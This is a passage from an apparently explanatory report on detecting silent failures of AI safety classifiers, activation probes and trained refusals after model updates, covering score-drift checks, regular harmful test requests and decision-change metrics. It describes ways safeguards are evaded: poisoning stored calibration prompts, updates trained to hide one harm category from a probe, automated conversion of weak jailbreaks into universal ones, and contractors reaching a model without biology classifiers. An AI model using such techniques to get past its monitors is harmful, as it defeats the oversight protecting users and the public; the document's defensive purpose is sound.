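But Sahoo and colleagues simulated the updates, and they acknowledge that real ones may have different effects. They describe the noise as about 2% of the representation's length, but one of their formulas indicates that they added it separately in each of 896 dimensions, which would bring it to about 60%. The real updates that Shire and Kim tested left the probes' ranking ability almost intact and mainly shifted the scores relative to the threshold, which is much easier to repair than a loss of ranking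 ability.

To detect such a shift without new labelled data, Shire and Kim run stored harmless prompts through the old and new models. They calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probe's scores for each model and estimate the share of harmless prompts above the threshold T:

share flagged = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The check raises an alarm if the estimated share at least doubles or falls by at least half. It caught 91.8% of the harmful shifts in the first set of tests and raised no alarm in 89.8% of the other cases. A check based on AUC caught 1.9% of the harmful shifts.

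The developer can then choose a new threshold that again flags 1% of the stored harmless prompts. This restored the intended false-alarm rate in the nine cases for which Shire and Kim report results. The stored prompts need protection, because replacing 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful ones raises the new threshold so much that the probe catches less than 2% of harmful prompts. Setting the threshold from recent customer traffic would be riskier, since a person who can only send text could then influence it.

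A classifier that reads only text does not depend on the model's activations, but a new model's text may still differ from the text the classifier was trained on. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that guard models did not perform reliably on replies from different language models. Output classifiers therefore need retesting after a model change too.

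### Ways to catch these failures

The most direct way to detect such a failure is to send the system known harmful test requests at regular intervals. In the worked example, ordinary traffic barely revealed that the classifier's block rate for harmful requests had dropped from 95% to 60%. If the developer sent 20 test requests, the classifier would block about 19 before the failure and about 12 after it. An alarm triggered by 15 or fewer blocks would detect the drop in about 95% of runs and go off wrongly in about one run in 400.

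Test requests have to cover every route that customers, contractors and staff use. A single test request on Anthropic's human feedback platforms should have revealed that the classifiers were off, but tests on its public website would have found nothing wrong.

Testers need to examine both the module's verdict and the final reply. If the main model refuses the test request, the system appears safe even when the module has stopped working. Llama 3's refusals hid Prompt Guard's failure on Bengali requests in this way.

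The test set should cover each kind of harm separately. Shire and Kim trained some updates to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. In three of five attempts on one category, neither the AUC check nor the check on harmless prompts detected the change, but a set of 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts for each category did. An attacker must control the update to do this, but an ordinary mistake could also affect only one category.

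Retesting is most important after a change to the model, the classifier or the software that connects them. *RADE* (2026) recommends running every new version on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from it. The fixed set shows what has changed since the last version, and the fresh set shows how the system handles unfamiliar requests. For a change from version t to version t + 1, the proposed measure is

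D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where g is the system's decision about a request x, such as to answer, refuse or ask a person. D is the share of requests on which the decision changed. A high value may reflect an improvement, so someone has to examine the changed cases.

D depends heavily on the choice of requests. On the traffic in the worked example, the drop in detection could change as few as 35 decisions in a million, a D of 0.0035%. On a test set where half the requests were harmful, the same drop would give a D of at least 17.5%. D also does not count cases where the decision remains "answer" but the answer becomes more dangerous, so testers still need to read or grade the replies.

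These tests catch only failures that the developer has thought of. Outsiders can find others, especially with good access. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI early versions of its classifiers, models with and without protection, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each safeguard. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic is using to improve its defences.

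Anyone who notices a problem also needs a way to report it. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. The access had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

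### Trained refusals can weaken unnoticed too

Trained refusal avoids some of these failures. Turning it off requires changing the model, not just setting a flag, and it applies wherever the same weights run. On the platforms where Anthropic's classifiers were off, whatever refusal training the models had was the only automatic protection.

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Shire and Kim cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data damaged a model's safety training. Llama 3.1 8B also refused fewer harmful requests after DeepSeek trained it further. A company that uses a model through an API may not know that the provider has changed it.

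The usual measures of training progress may not reveal the damage. Bajaj describes an error in a widely used open-source training library that made part of the calculation wrong while the progress measures looked normal. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with the specification of another model. Developers use the same kind of training to teach models to refuse, though the error was not specific to refusals.

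Regular test requests work for trained refusals as well as for modules, but a module can give the developer more to inspect afterwards. A separate classifier can record a score, a verdict and its version number for every request, and the developer can run old traffic through a new version to compare the results. A model that answers a harmful request leaves only the conversation, with no record of a safeguard checking the request and allowing it. Someone then has to read the transcripts or have another model read them, as Anthropic did for the months when its classifiers kept no log.
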